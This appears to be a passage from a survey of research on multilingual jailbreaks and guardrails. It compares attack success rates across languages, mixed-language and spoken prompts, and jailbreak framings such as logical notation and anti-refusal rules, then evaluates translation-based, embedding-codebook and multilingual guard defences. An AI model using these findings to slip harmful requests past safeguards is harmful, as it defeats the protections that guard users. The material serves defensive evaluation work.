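- Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026), in *SpeechJBB*, who tested spoken prompts

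In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) also began with unguarded models, but then tried two ways of stopping the harmful responses.

Companies may run their own filters behind a commercial interface, and a researcher can't always tell a block by the filter from a refusal by the model. In the one study that counted visible blocks, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, the interface to the Grok models blocked only 0.2 to 0.8 percent of prompts, depending on the language.

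### GPT-4 in 2023

Yong and colleagues translated 520 harmful instructions into twelve languages with Google Translate, sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and translated the answers back into English. People then labelled each answer. The table gives percentages for English and five of the twelve languages.

| Language | Engaged with the request | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0 |
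| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |

The paper's headline figure of 79 percent is the share of requests that GPT-4 engaged with in at least one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, so the attacker gets four tries at each request. If those tries were independent, the rates in the table would give a combined success rate of 84 percent.

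Even in 2023, a language could be too obscure to make a good attack. GPT-4 refused Hmong prompts least often, but it engaged with far fewer of them than of the Zulu prompts because it often failed to understand them. Some unclear answers only named the language or translated the prompt. Others repeated phrases or mistook a request for a computer script for one about a play.

Deng and colleagues tested ChatGPT and the same version of GPT-4 on their human-translated MultiJail prompts. They sent each request once on its own and once with an English jailbreak instruction. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses.

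| Model and prompt | English request | Average of nine other languages |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, request alone | 0.6 | 10.2 |
| ChatGPT, with jailbreak instruction | 72.1 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4, request alone | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4, with jailbreak instruction | 28.3 | 40.7 |

Comparing the results with the English column separates the effect of the jailbreak instruction from the effect of the language. For GPT-4, changing the language raised attack success by 5 points for a plain request and 12 points for a jailbreak prompt, so the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects. For ChatGPT, it was roughly equal to the sum. In both models, the jailbreak instruction had a much larger effect than the language.

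Without the instruction, GPT-4 gave unsafe responses to 3.6 percent of prompts in high-resource languages and 10.2 percent in low-resource ones. With the instruction, the language's resource level made less difference. Deng and colleagues suggest that the instruction mostly determines the model's decision, so the language has less effect.

### Plain requests and jailbreak prompts in ten languages

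Atil and colleagues repeated this comparison on newer models and found that a jailbreak can reverse the order of the languages by attack success. They tested six models on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 520 from AdvBench, which Yong and colleagues had used. One jailbreak rewrites the request in formal logical notation, and only the names inside the formula change from language to language. The other surrounds the request with rules against refusing and an optimised string of tokens.

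GPT-4o judged the responses in their original language. Native speakers checked samples in every language except Swahili, and their agreement ranged from 0.70 in Bengali to 0.86 in English, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses from Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench.

| Language | Plain request | Logical notation | Rules and added string |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 74 | 94.5 |
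| Arabic | 19 | 67.5 | 92 |
| Turkish | 46.5 | 63 | 90.5 |
| Swahili | 45 | 42 | 81 |
| Bengali | 54 | 30.5 | 72.5 |
| Telugu | 50 | 40 | 60 |

A plain request was eight times as likely to get an unsafe answer in Telugu as in English. Rewriting the request in logical notation raised the rate of unsafe answers to 74 percent in English but lowered it to 40 percent in Telugu. Combining Telugu with logical notation was therefore less effective than using either alone.

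Atil and colleagues suggest that models are better at interpreting unusual prompts in languages they know well. Their unsafe rates leave out invalid responses, so a low rate in Telugu may reflect confusion as well as refusal.

Only three of the six models showed the reversal under the second jailbreak. GPT-4o, one of the exceptions, gave unsafe answers to 15 percent of the English requests and 82 percent of the Bengali ones. On AdvBench the gap was wider, at 11 and 92.5 percent.

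| Model | English | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 88 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 85.5 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.5 | 72.5 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.5 | 87.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 82 | 38.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 13 | 16 |

The order reversed only in the three models where the jailbreak already succeeded almost every time in English. Changing the language could hardly reduce their refusals further, so it could only make the prompt harder to understand. The other three models still refused some English prompts, and changing the language made them refuse less often. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, usually detected the jailbreak in English and refused, but it gave unsafe answers to 44 percent of the Turkish prompts and 47.5 percent of the Swahili ones.

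This explanation comes from comparing six models after the fact, and the results for the logical-notation jailbreak fit it less well. With that jailbreak, Llama-3.1-70B's unsafe rate fell from 66.5 percent in English to 27 percent in Telugu, while GPT-4o's was about as high in Bengali as in English. A developer therefore can't predict which language will make a system least safe from the languages' resource tiers or from results with a different jailbreak.

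### Checking the responses

Atil and colleagues then trained a small classifier as an output guardrail. A multilingual model turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and one or two further layers label the response safe or unsafe. Some versions also received the user's prompt or an estimate of the response's emotional tone. All training examples were Qwen2.5-7B's responses to plain HarmBench requests.

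On all six models' responses to jailbreak prompts, the best versions had an F1 of 0.87 for logical notation and 0.89 for the other attack. On the other five models' responses to plain requests, the best F1 was only 0.68, with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.89. Part of that drop is probably because a smaller share of these responses were unsafe, which lowers precision. The user's prompt was the only extra input that improved results for every type of embedding, which agrees with the case for letting output guardrails read the prompt.

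These figures are for the best of 18 versions, picked by their scores on the test data, so they would probably be lower on new responses. Atil and colleagues report F1 but not the ASR with the classifier in place. If the classifier's recall were also 0.89 on GPT-4o's harmful Bengali answers, it would reduce the 82 percent ASR to about 9 percent. But the 0.89 covers all languages and models together, and the classifier also treats invalid responses as unsafe, so its recall on harmful Bengali answers could be quite different.

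The second defence was an instruction that has the target model verify its own safety. For this defence, languages can be compared using the published results. Under the jailbreak with rules and an added string, GPT-4o's ASR fell from 15 to 0.5 percent in English and from 82 to 25 percent in Bengali. Both drops are large, but the Bengali rate was about five times the English rate before the defence and about fifty times after it.

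The instruction also made some models more vulnerable. It raised the attack success rate of the same jailbreak in English on Llama-3.1-70B from 47.5 to about 85 percent. The instruction worked best on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because they follow instructions more reliably.

### Models that are least safe in English

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found many cases in which even plain requests succeeded most often in English. It ran the MultiJail prompts on 61 configurations of 16 commercial models from five companies, with most models tested at several randomness settings. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times, which gave 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 scored the responses from 1 (a full violation) to 5 (a safe refusal), and scores of 4 and 5 counted as safe.

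Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so the 22 results are not independent. If each model is counted once, six of 16 were least safe in English. DeepSeek's overall unsafe rate was about 3 percent, so its differences between languages were also small.

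Grok's unsafe rate was higher in English (22.0 percent) than in Bengali (12.3 percent). For the versions that answer without reasoning first, the rates were 35.4 and 18.8 percent. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, which is the more familiar pattern.

The researchers repeated the test on XSafety, another multilingual set of harmful prompts, and found that 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. Only eight of these used Grok, and another eight used GPT models that had not shown this reversal on MultiJail. A model can therefore look least safe in English on one set of prompts and not on another. The researchers do not know what causes the reversal, but they suggest that companies may have set different targets for helpfulness and safety.

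### A model of prompts, languages and target models

An ASR by itself can't show whether a model failed because it is unsafe in general, because the language is difficult or because one prompt was unusual. The study separates these with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the target models are the students, and a safe response is a correct answer. The probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L is

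$$P(\text{safe}_{ijL})=\sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other terms are:

- θ, the model's general safety, measured in English
- δ, how much safer (positive) or less safe (negative) that model is in language L
- β, how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English
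- γ, the added difficulty that language L gives every prompt
- τ, any remaining difficulty of this prompt in this language
- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Take a model with θ = 0.92, the average in the study, and a prompt with α = 2.72, also the average. The study lists no individual values of β or γ, so suppose that β = 0 and, for some other language, γ = 0.20. In English the prediction is

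$$\sigma\big(2.72\times(0.92-0)\big)=\sigma(2.50)\approx 0.92$$

so the model would answer harmfully about 8 percent of the time. In the other language, let δ be −0.26, the average, and let τ be zero at first:

$$\sigma\big(2.72\times[(0.92-0.26)-(0+0.20+0)]\big)=\sigma(1.25)\approx 0.78$$

The harmful rate is now 22 percent. If this prompt also has a τ of 0.46, the median size in the study, the two sides of the subtraction are equal and the harmful rate is 50 percent. A fairly typical effect specific to one prompt in one language can therefore change the harmful rate more than the language as a whole does.

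Separating the terms requires assumptions. If every model did worse in Swahili, the data alone could not show whether Swahili is difficult (γ) or each model is weak in it (δ). To keep γ and τ apart, the researchers picked 40 prompts that behaved similarly in all ten languages and held τ close to zero for them. They also pushed the other values of τ towards zero unless the data strongly supported a larger one. The reversal doesn't depend on using English as the baseline. When each of the other nine languages was the baseline instead, 19 to 22 configurations were still least safe in English.

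The model also predicts results it was not fitted to. Its AUROC for telling safe from unsafe responses was 0.94 when the researchers withheld a random fifth of the data, and 0.875 when they withheld a whole language. When they withheld all of one company's models, its AUROC was 0.834, lower than the 0.863 from a simple table of how often other models had answered each prompt safely.

### Misunderstood prompts

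Grok might seem safer in Bengali only because it doesn't understand Bengali. To check, the researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to find responses that showed a failure to understand the language, then recalculated Grok's unsafe rates without those responses.

| Language | Responses showing incomprehension | Unsafe rate | Unsafe rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
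| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

The correction changed every rate by less than one point, and English stayed 6 to 10 points above the other three. The researchers also read 300 pairs of prompts and responses from the configurations that were least safe in English. They found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages. The check could miss some misunderstandings because it counted any refusal as a sign of understanding, even if the model had recognised only a single alarming word. But widespread confusion should also have produced many off-topic answers, and there were few.

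Translation quality accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, but a few prompts were badly mistranslated. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming a car. Its τ was 8.2, and 57 percent of the responses to it counted as unsafe. The softer wording had probably removed the reason to refuse, so this result reflects the translation more than the models' safety training in Bengali.

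Some prompts with a very high τ had perfect translations. Of 30 such cases, native speakers attributed 12 to concepts unfamiliar to the language's speakers, such as the US Social Security number, or to wording that sounded less threatening in translation. High τ values were also more common for theft and weapons than for abstract harms such as discrimination.

The study found almost no relation between τ and the number of tokens in the translation relative to the English prompt. This counts against the idea that splitting a particular prompt into more fragments weakens refusal. It does not rule out an effect that applies to a whole language, which would appear in γ or δ.

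### Inconsistent refusals

Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages. Over ten attempts with the same configuration, more prompts received both refusals and answers in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili than in English.

This matters when an attacker can retry, because repeating a request helps only if the response can change. Testing each prompt once therefore probably understates the risk more in Swahili than in English, unless an input guardrail blocks the Swahili prompt every time.

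### Mixing languages in one prompt

Yoo and colleagues created CSRT, the mixed-language test set, and first ran it on target models in 2024. Researchers later used it on guard models. Its prompts contain nearly eight languages on average. The table averages results for six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. "Understood" means the response was relevant to the request, whether or not it complied.

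| Prompt | ASR | Understood |
|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2% | 92.8% |
| Javanese | 26.0% | 63.2% |
| Mixed (CSRT) | 30.4% | 74.4% |

The paper reports a 46.7 percent increase over English, but in these results the attack success rate more than doubled. Most of the increase comes from using a language other than English, since mixing languages added only about four percentage points to the rate for Javanese.

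The models understood the mixed prompts better than the Javanese ones, perhaps because about a fifth of the text was English. That better understanding could explain the extra four points. A mixed prompt may be unfamiliar enough to weaken a refusal but still have enough common words for the model to follow it. Adding more languages or using lower-resource ones raised the attack success rate further. Claude 3 Sonnet was the exception. It gave harmful answers to 3 percent of the mixed prompts but 13 percent of the Korean ones.

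Akinode and colleagues tested prompts that mix English with one African language at a time, which is closer to ordinary speech than mixing eight languages. Native speakers corrected the prompts. For all six models in the published comparison, the average attack success rate was lower with the mixed prompts than with the same requests written wholly in the African language. The drop was 0.9 points for three of the models and 7.9 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Off-target answers also became rarer, falling from about 21 to 13 percent for GPT-4o.

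The English words evidently helped the models understand, but they also seem to have helped them recognise the harm. Mixing in English therefore affected the attack success rate differently from mixing in eight languages, even though both gave the models familiar words.

### African languages

TukaBench covers Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, isiXhosa and Yoruba. GPT-4.1 labelled each response as a jailbreak, a refusal or a deflection, an answer that misses the point without refusing. Earlier studies often left deflections out of their main results or grouped them with safe responses. The table gives percentages for direct requests, without an added attack, for five of the 16 models and for the average of all 16. The figures for African languages exclude isiXhosa.

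| Model | ASR: English / African | Refused: English / African | Deflected: English / African |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.5 / 23.5 | 79.0 / 60.7 | 4.5 / 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 / 9.3 | 90.7 / 83.1 | 3.5 / 7.6 |
| Grok-4 | 23.1 / 9.0 | 72.1 / 78.7 | 4.8 / 12.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 / 32.6 | 81.0 / 43.4 | 5.0 / 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 / 7.5 | 80.7 / 79.9 | 8.4 / 12.6 |
| Average | 15.8 / 17.2 | 78.1 / 62.7 | 6.1 / 20.1 |

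On average, refusals fell by 15 percentage points, but the attack success rate (ASR) rose by less than two. Most of the lost refusals became deflections. Deflections also increased on harmless prompts, so they are not simply refusals worded differently. GPT-4o deflected 13 percent of harmless prompts in English and about 27 percent in the African languages. Grok-4 again did better outside English and refused more often there, which supports the earlier finding about Grok.

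The average ASR rises only slightly, but the rise is much larger on part of the benchmark. TukaBench combines three sets of harmful prompts, and the results differ between them. The next table averages the published rates for nine of the models.

| Prompt set | English ASR | African-language ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Existing English prompts, translated faithfully | 5.8% | 15.3% |
| The same prompts, adapted to African settings | 17.0% | 20.5% |
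| New prompts about African settings | 22.5% | 20.1% |

With a faithful translation, which comes closest to changing only the language, the attack success rate (ASR) nearly tripled. On the new prompts, it fell slightly. The way the new prompts were selected may explain the difference. People wrote them in English, and the researchers dropped the ones that GPT-5.2 easily refused. English refusals are already weak on the remaining prompts, so another language has less room to weaken them further.

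Akinode and colleagues conclude that cultural detail makes models more vulnerable. The first two rows support this, but most of the effect also appears in English, where adapting the prompts added 11 points before translation. The adapted prompts are not exact equivalents of the originals, so some may be easier to answer.

All of these rates depend on GPT-4.1 as the judge, and it was unreliable in several of the languages. It agreed with the majority of three native speakers on 80 percent of responses in Swahili but only 57 percent in Amharic. People labelled 26 percent of GPT-5.2's responses to the 50 prompts they checked as jailbreaks, whereas GPT-4.1 labelled 9 percent as jailbreaks across the full set. Those 50 prompts may have been unusually difficult, but the gap suggests that the published attack success rates could be too low.

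### Spoken prompts

Ceccatelli and colleagues turned 100 harmful prompts into synthetic speech in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and in every pairing of these languages. They played the recordings to nine models that accept audio. The table gives average percentages.

| Speech | ASR | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 16.4 | 81.5 | 2.0 |
| English and another language | 17.0 | 79.3 | 3.7 |
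| Two languages other than English | 20.9 | 69.8 | 9.3 |

Adding a second language made little difference when one of the two was English. When neither was English, the attack success rate (ASR) rose by about 4.5 percentage points, and refusals fell in eight of the nine models. The ASR rose from 6.8 to 16.8 percent for GPT-4o and from 2.7 to 7.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For SALMoNN, an older open model, the ASR fell from 24.8 to 10.7 percent.

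The comparison exaggerates the effect of mixing. The five languages in the first row include English, which usually had the lowest ASR, so part of the rise comes from removing it. A fairer baseline for French mixed with Italian would be French alone and Italian alone. The judge's labels also matched human labels less often on mixtures without English (77 percent) than on those with it (92 percent), though the judge very rarely confused a refusal with a jailbreak.

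All five languages are high-resource, and several of the models that understood speech best were also among the easiest to jailbreak. Misunderstanding therefore explains less here than it does for Amharic or Igbo. A text guardrail would depend on a transcript, and transcription errors could hide a harmful word. None of the nine models had such a guardrail in this test.

### From the target model to the guarded system

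Another language raises the ASR of a guarded system only if the filter misses the prompt and the target model both understands it and complies. With an input guardrail, the ASR in language L is

$$\text{ASR}_L = P(\text{pass})\times P(\text{understand}\mid\text{pass})\times P(\text{comply}\mid\text{pass, understand})$$

The first factor is the pass-guardrail rate (PGR), and the product of the other two is the share of passed prompts that draw a harmful response. An output guardrail would multiply the result by the share of those harmful responses it misses.

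A change of language can push these factors in opposite directions. Some hypothetical figures show how.

| Case | Pass | Understand | Comply | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10% | 98% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | 40% | 50% | 15% | 3.0% |
| Swahili, after the target model learns the language better | 40% | 95% | 15% | 5.7% |
| Swahili, after it also learns to refuse in the language | 40% | 95% | 3% | 1.1% |

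In the second row, the filter misses four times as many prompts as in English, but the ASR is only three times as high because the target model misunderstands half of the prompts that reach it. In the last row, the filter is just as poor, but the system is almost as safe as in English.

Nobody can fill in this table by combining the PGR from one study with the compliance rate from another, because the prompts that a filter misses may be the ones the target model refuses, or the ones it answers most readily. Wang and colleagues tested a complete system, GuardReasoner with Llama-3, on the Bengali MultiJail prompts. They measured a PGR of 35 percent for GuardReasoner and an ASR of 2.9 percent for the whole system. But they did not run the same prompts in English, so their result can't show how much of that ASR is due to Bengali.

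The third row of the table suggests that a system that looks safe today could become less safe when its target model improves. If a filter misses many Amharic prompts but the target model answers them with off-topic text, the measured ASR is low. A better target model could raise it even if the filter stays the same. This is an inference, since TukaBench included no filter, but its results show how it could happen. On the new Amharic prompts, Grok-3 deflected 50 percent and answered 13 percent harmfully, while its successor, Grok-4.3, deflected 27 percent and answered 18 percent harmfully.

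Better comprehension does not always raise the ASR. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, deflections in the African languages fell from 15.8 to 7.6 percent, and the ASR fell from 23.5 to 9.3 percent. GPT-5.2 had evidently become better at both understanding these languages and refusing in them. A developer who replaces the target model behind an existing filter would need to measure the ASR again in each language, even if the filter's test results have not changed.

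## Methods for making guardrails work across languages

The simplest way to make an English filter work in Thai is to translate each prompt into English and classify the translation. Developers can also compare prompts with known English attacks, train a guard model on many languages, or train it to represent an attack the same way regardless of language.

### Translating into English first

A developer who translates every prompt into English needs only an English classifier and English training data. In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) at Meta tested this approach on toxic comments that people had written and labelled in 17 languages. They measured AUROC, so the results do not depend on the choice of threshold.

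The best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best off-the-shelf classifier run on the original text in 13 of 16 languages. Compared with classifiers trained on the same kind of comments in the same language, translation did better in only three of seven languages. Both comparisons use the best of many combinations, picked by their test scores, so a developer who has to choose in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

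Translating text into English before classifying it helped most in languages with plenty of web text and good machine translation. It therefore helps least in languages where other filters are also weak, and Bell and colleagues warn that it could widen the gap between languages. Even so, in six of seven low-resource languages, a small English classifier run on translations was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B used directly as the judge.

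Translators with safety training sometimes refuse to translate harmful text. Further training on translation examples made Llama 3.1 8B refuse less often in every language, and a manual check of a sample of its earlier refusals found that none remained. But the training improved detection in only 11 of the 17 languages, mostly high-resource ones. A guardrail also needs a rule for any prompts the translator still refuses. Letting them through would admit some of the most harmful prompts, while blocking them would make the translator a second, uncalibrated filter.

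A more basic weakness is that the filter and the target model receive different texts. If the translator softens a request, as happened to the MultiJail question about hot-wiring a car, the filter may let through a prompt that the target model understands in its original wording. A language model used as a translator might also follow a jailbreak prompt's instructions instead of translating them. Social media comments rarely contain such instructions, so the results for toxic comments may not carry over to jailbreak prompts.

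### Comparing prompts with known English attacks

Alanova and colleagues avoid translation by using an embedding model that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, even in different languages. Their filter needs no training:

1. Collect known English attacks. The researchers started with 15,237 unsafe prompts from a public collection, removed duplicates and damaged text, and kept a prompt only if Prompt Guard or Qwen3Guard also labelled it unsafe. This left 13,811 prompts, the "codebook".
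2. Convert each one into an embedding of 1,024 numbers, scaled to length 1.
3. Convert each incoming prompt in the same way, whatever its language.
4. Compare it with every codebook entry and keep the highest similarity.
5. Block the prompt if that similarity reaches the threshold.

For a prompt x with embedding f(x), and a codebook C of embeddings c, the score is

$$s(x)=\max_{c\in C} f(x)^{\top}c$$

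Because every embedding has length 1, this product is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for embeddings at right angles. Suppose an English prompt has similarities of 0.58, 0.71 and 0.83 to three known attacks. Its score is 0.83, so a threshold of 0.79 blocks it. If its Arabic translation scores only 0.76, the same threshold lets it through.

The researchers translated English test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic with Google Translate and with M2M100, an open translation model. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that the main embedding model, BGE-M3, caught at a false positive rate (FPR) of at most 1 percent. Ranges span the results from the two translators.

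| Test prompts | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the codebook | 25.6 | 22.2 | 21.6–22.8 | 20.1–21.1 |
| Standard attack templates | 91.9 | 82.9–85.3 | 80.1–87.7 | 78.5–82.3 |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0 | 14.0–18.0 | 17.0–21.0 | 17.0–21.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3 | 5.2–5.8 | 4.5–5.3 | 6.1–6.4 |

On standard templates, the filter caught most attacks in every language, and translation reduced the share it caught by 4 to 13 points. On Aegis 2.0, which covers many kinds of harmful request, it caught almost nothing. Its recall there was lowest in English, so language can't be the main obstacle. Many harmful requests in Aegis 2.0 don't resemble the attacks in the codebook. Two other embedding models did no better, catching between 1.7 and 7.3 percent.

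The low recall on prompts from the codebook's own collection is more surprising. The filter gave high scores to those attacks but also to many of the harmless prompts, so keeping the FPR at 1 percent required a strict threshold that many of the attacks didn't reach. At that FPR, detection was reliable only on the standard templates, although Alanova and colleagues describe it as reliable on both the templates and this collection.

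A larger codebook does not solve the problem, because adding entries can raise a prompt's highest similarity but never lower it, and harmless prompts score higher as well. At one fixed threshold, going from a quarter of the codebook to all of it raised the share of harmful English prompts caught from 95 to 98 percent, and the share of harmless ones blocked from 63 to 80 percent. Developers who add new attacks to the codebook would have to keep raising the threshold to hold false alarms steady.

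The same trade-off affects the paper's best result, an average fall of 96.2 percent in successful attacks on the codebook's own collection. In the Russian test with Qwen3-4B, the filter blocked 98 percent of harmful prompts, but it caught only 22 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The filter must have used a much looser threshold in the attack test, so a developer cannot expect both the 96 percent reduction and the low false positive rate.

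On the standard templates, the filter reduced successful attacks by only 50 percent on average. When M2M100 translated these prompts into Russian, the filter blocked about 72 percent of them but only 53 percent of the ones that worked on Qwen3-4B, reducing successful attacks from 94 to 44.

### One threshold or one per language

A single threshold can look accurate overall while blocking a much larger share of harmless prompts in one language than in another. Suppose that 90 percent of a chatbot's harmless prompts are in English and 10 percent are in Arabic. If the filter blocks 0.5 percent of the English ones and 5.5 percent of the Arabic ones, its overall FPR is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1 percent. A developer who checks only that figure would miss that harmless Arabic prompts are blocked eleven times as often as English ones.

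With the codebook, English speakers would have harmless prompts blocked more often. Alanova and colleagues propose a single threshold of 0.66, calibrated on English. On the standard templates, this threshold keeps the false positive rate below 2 percent in every language. On JailbreakBench, the published rates that fit this threshold show the filter blocking 55 percent of harmless prompts in English and 32 percent of the same prompts after M2M100 translated them into Arabic.

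The alternative is to choose a separate threshold for each language L, the lowest one that keeps its false positive rate within a limit α:

$$\tau_L=\min\{\tau : \text{FPR}_L(\tau)\le\alpha\}$$

This requires enough harmless prompts in every language. If a filter blocks five of 500 harmless prompts, the measured FPR is 1 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 percent. For a developer to be 95 percent confident that the FPR is below 0.1 percent, the filter must block none of about 3,000 harmless prompts in each language.

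The harmless prompts also have to resemble real traffic, because the kind of harmless prompt affects the codebook threshold more than the language does. In English alone, the threshold that gives an FPR of 1 percent ranges from 0.68 on the standard templates to 0.81 on JailbreakBench. Between languages on the same test set, it varies by no more than 0.08.

The choice of translator also affects how often the filter blocks harmless prompts. At one threshold, it blocked 29 percent of harmless prompts when M2M100 translated them into Arabic and 46 percent of the same prompts when Google did. A threshold set on machine-translated Arabic may therefore be wrong for prompts that people write in Arabic themselves.

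The system must also identify the language before it can pick a threshold. This is difficult for short messages and for languages written in a script they don't usually use, such as Bengali in Latin letters. On the codebook's own collection, the threshold is 0.79 for English and 0.73 for Arabic, so an Arabic prompt misidentified as English is more likely to pass.

Mixed-language prompts need their own rule. Applying the lowest threshold of any language present would stop people from hiding an Arabic request inside English text, but it would also block many harmless prompts. At a threshold of 0.725, close to the Arabic one, the codebook filter blocked 28 percent of harmless English prompts. Scoring each language's part separately would avoid that, but it could miss a request whose meaning depends on both parts. Calibrating a separate threshold for mixed text requires harmless mixed-language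 prompts, which are scarcer than harmless prompts in one language.

Equal false positive rates across languages do not guarantee equal protection. If a guard distinguishes harmful from harmless Tamil prompts poorly, as Llama Guard 4 does, a threshold that reduces its false positives will also lower its recall.

### Training on many languages

Most multilingual guard models learn from examples translated from English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that such translations make up much of the multilingual training data for PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard, which covers 119. Anthropic also translates some of the training data for its Constitutional Classifiers.

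In *HaloGuard 1.0*, Astroware AI first translated only the harmful training prompts, and the guard learned to treat text in non-Latin scripts as dangerous. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. Astroware AI then translated each harmful prompt together with a harmless twin that keeps the topic and vocabulary but changes the purpose. For example, a request for help with shoplifting might be paired with a question about how courts punish shoplifting. Because both kinds of prompt appear in every language, the guard cannot tell from the language or the alarming words whether a prompt is harmful.

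The finished guard covers 46 languages, and translations make up about 62 percent of its training and evaluation data. Two kinds of bad translation nearly spoiled that data. In one case, a translator answered a request with a refusal in Swahili. The check for refusals searched for English phrases and missed it, so the refusal was stored as a harmless prompt. The developers now compare each translation's embedding with those of 16 standard refusals, much as the codebook filter compares prompts with attacks. This works well because refusals are formulaic: they scored between 0.85 and 0.95, while real translations scored between 0.40 and 0.61. The other problem was repetition, which affected more than 27 percent of one translator's Yoruba output.

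The smaller version of HaloGuard, with 0.8 billion parameters, missed 9.5 percent of harmful prompts and blocked 4.3 percent of harmless ones, averaged over seven general test sets. Its training data has some gaps because the developers translated plain requests and their paired counterparts but kept the jailbreak framings in English. They also told the translator to write Hindi only in its own script, although many people type it in Latin letters.

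*YuFeng-XGuard* describes a different use of translation. Alibaba's developers translated a safety dataset into 25 languages and discarded examples whose label no longer fitted the translation. In some training examples, the guard's explanation starts by translating the prompt into a language the model knows well. In others, the explanation mixes in words from the original prompt. Mixing languages in explanations is not the same as training the guard on mixed-language prompts.

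Alibaba compared its guard with other guards on two multilingual test sets. PolyGuardPrompts comes from PolyGuard's own developers, and RTP-LX contains toxic prompts. The table gives F1 scores for prompts.

| Guard model | PolyGuardPrompts | RTP-LX |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict mode | 86.6 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose mode | 82.6 | 48.9 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 86.0 | 79.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 85.8 | 82.1 |
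| YuFeng-XGuard (0.6B) | 85.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 68.5 | 46.1 |

*SingGuard* (2026), which introduces another guard model, reports almost the same fall for Qwen3Guard's loose mode, from 84.1 to 52.0. It warns that some guards' high precision hides low recall, because they flag few non-English prompts. But Qwen3Guard's low score on RTP-LX is mainly due to its mode. Strict mode uses the same model on the same prompts and scores 36 points higher, because it counts "controversial" text as unsafe. Developers can therefore fix most of the problem by switching modes, without retraining the model.

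The strongest guards in the table score within a point of one another on PolyGuardPrompts, so these results don't show which training method is best. F1 also doesn't show how often a guard blocks harmless prompts. In Tasawong and colleagues' independent test, PolyGuard blocked about a third of them in both English and Tamil.

Developers can also try to cover many languages with training data from a few. *CREST* (2025) presents a guard with half a billion parameters that was trained on 13 high-resource languages and supports more than 100. Its developers grouped languages by how similarly an existing multilingual model represents them, then trained the guard on high-resource languages from the groups. A low-resource language should benefit from training in a high-resource language from its group, but this depends on the existing model representing both languages well.

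A guardrail that covers a language may not cover every region where people speak it. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of moderation in Taiwan, points out that developers usually test guardrails by language, although the same Chinese word can mean different things in different regions. Data translated from English will contain few examples of these regional meanings.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A guard model that writes out its reasoning can restate a foreign-language request before judging it. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build MrGuard, a guard for prompts. They report that on several multilingual test sets, it classified prompts more accurately than every other guard they compared.

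The developers trained Llama 3.1 8B in two stages. The model first learned from worked examples, then went through reinforcement learning, in which it wrote several answers to each prompt and learned to favour those that scored above the group's average. The developers also controlled the order of the training examples, a method known as curriculum learning.

Alibaba's experiments suggest that the reinforcement learning is essential. The company trained two versions of YuFeng-XGuard on part of its data, one with reinforcement learning and one without, and tested each with the verdict before the explanation and with the verdict after it. The table shows their F1 scores on multilingual prompts.

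| Training | Verdict first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 76.3 | 74.2 |
| With reinforcement learning | 76.5 | 79.3 |

Having the guard explain its reasoning before giving a verdict made it worse unless it was also trained with reinforcement learning. With that training, explaining first added almost three points on multilingual prompts but only 0.1 on the general prompt tests, so reasoning may matter more when the language is less familiar. But the gain on multilingual responses was only 0.3 points.

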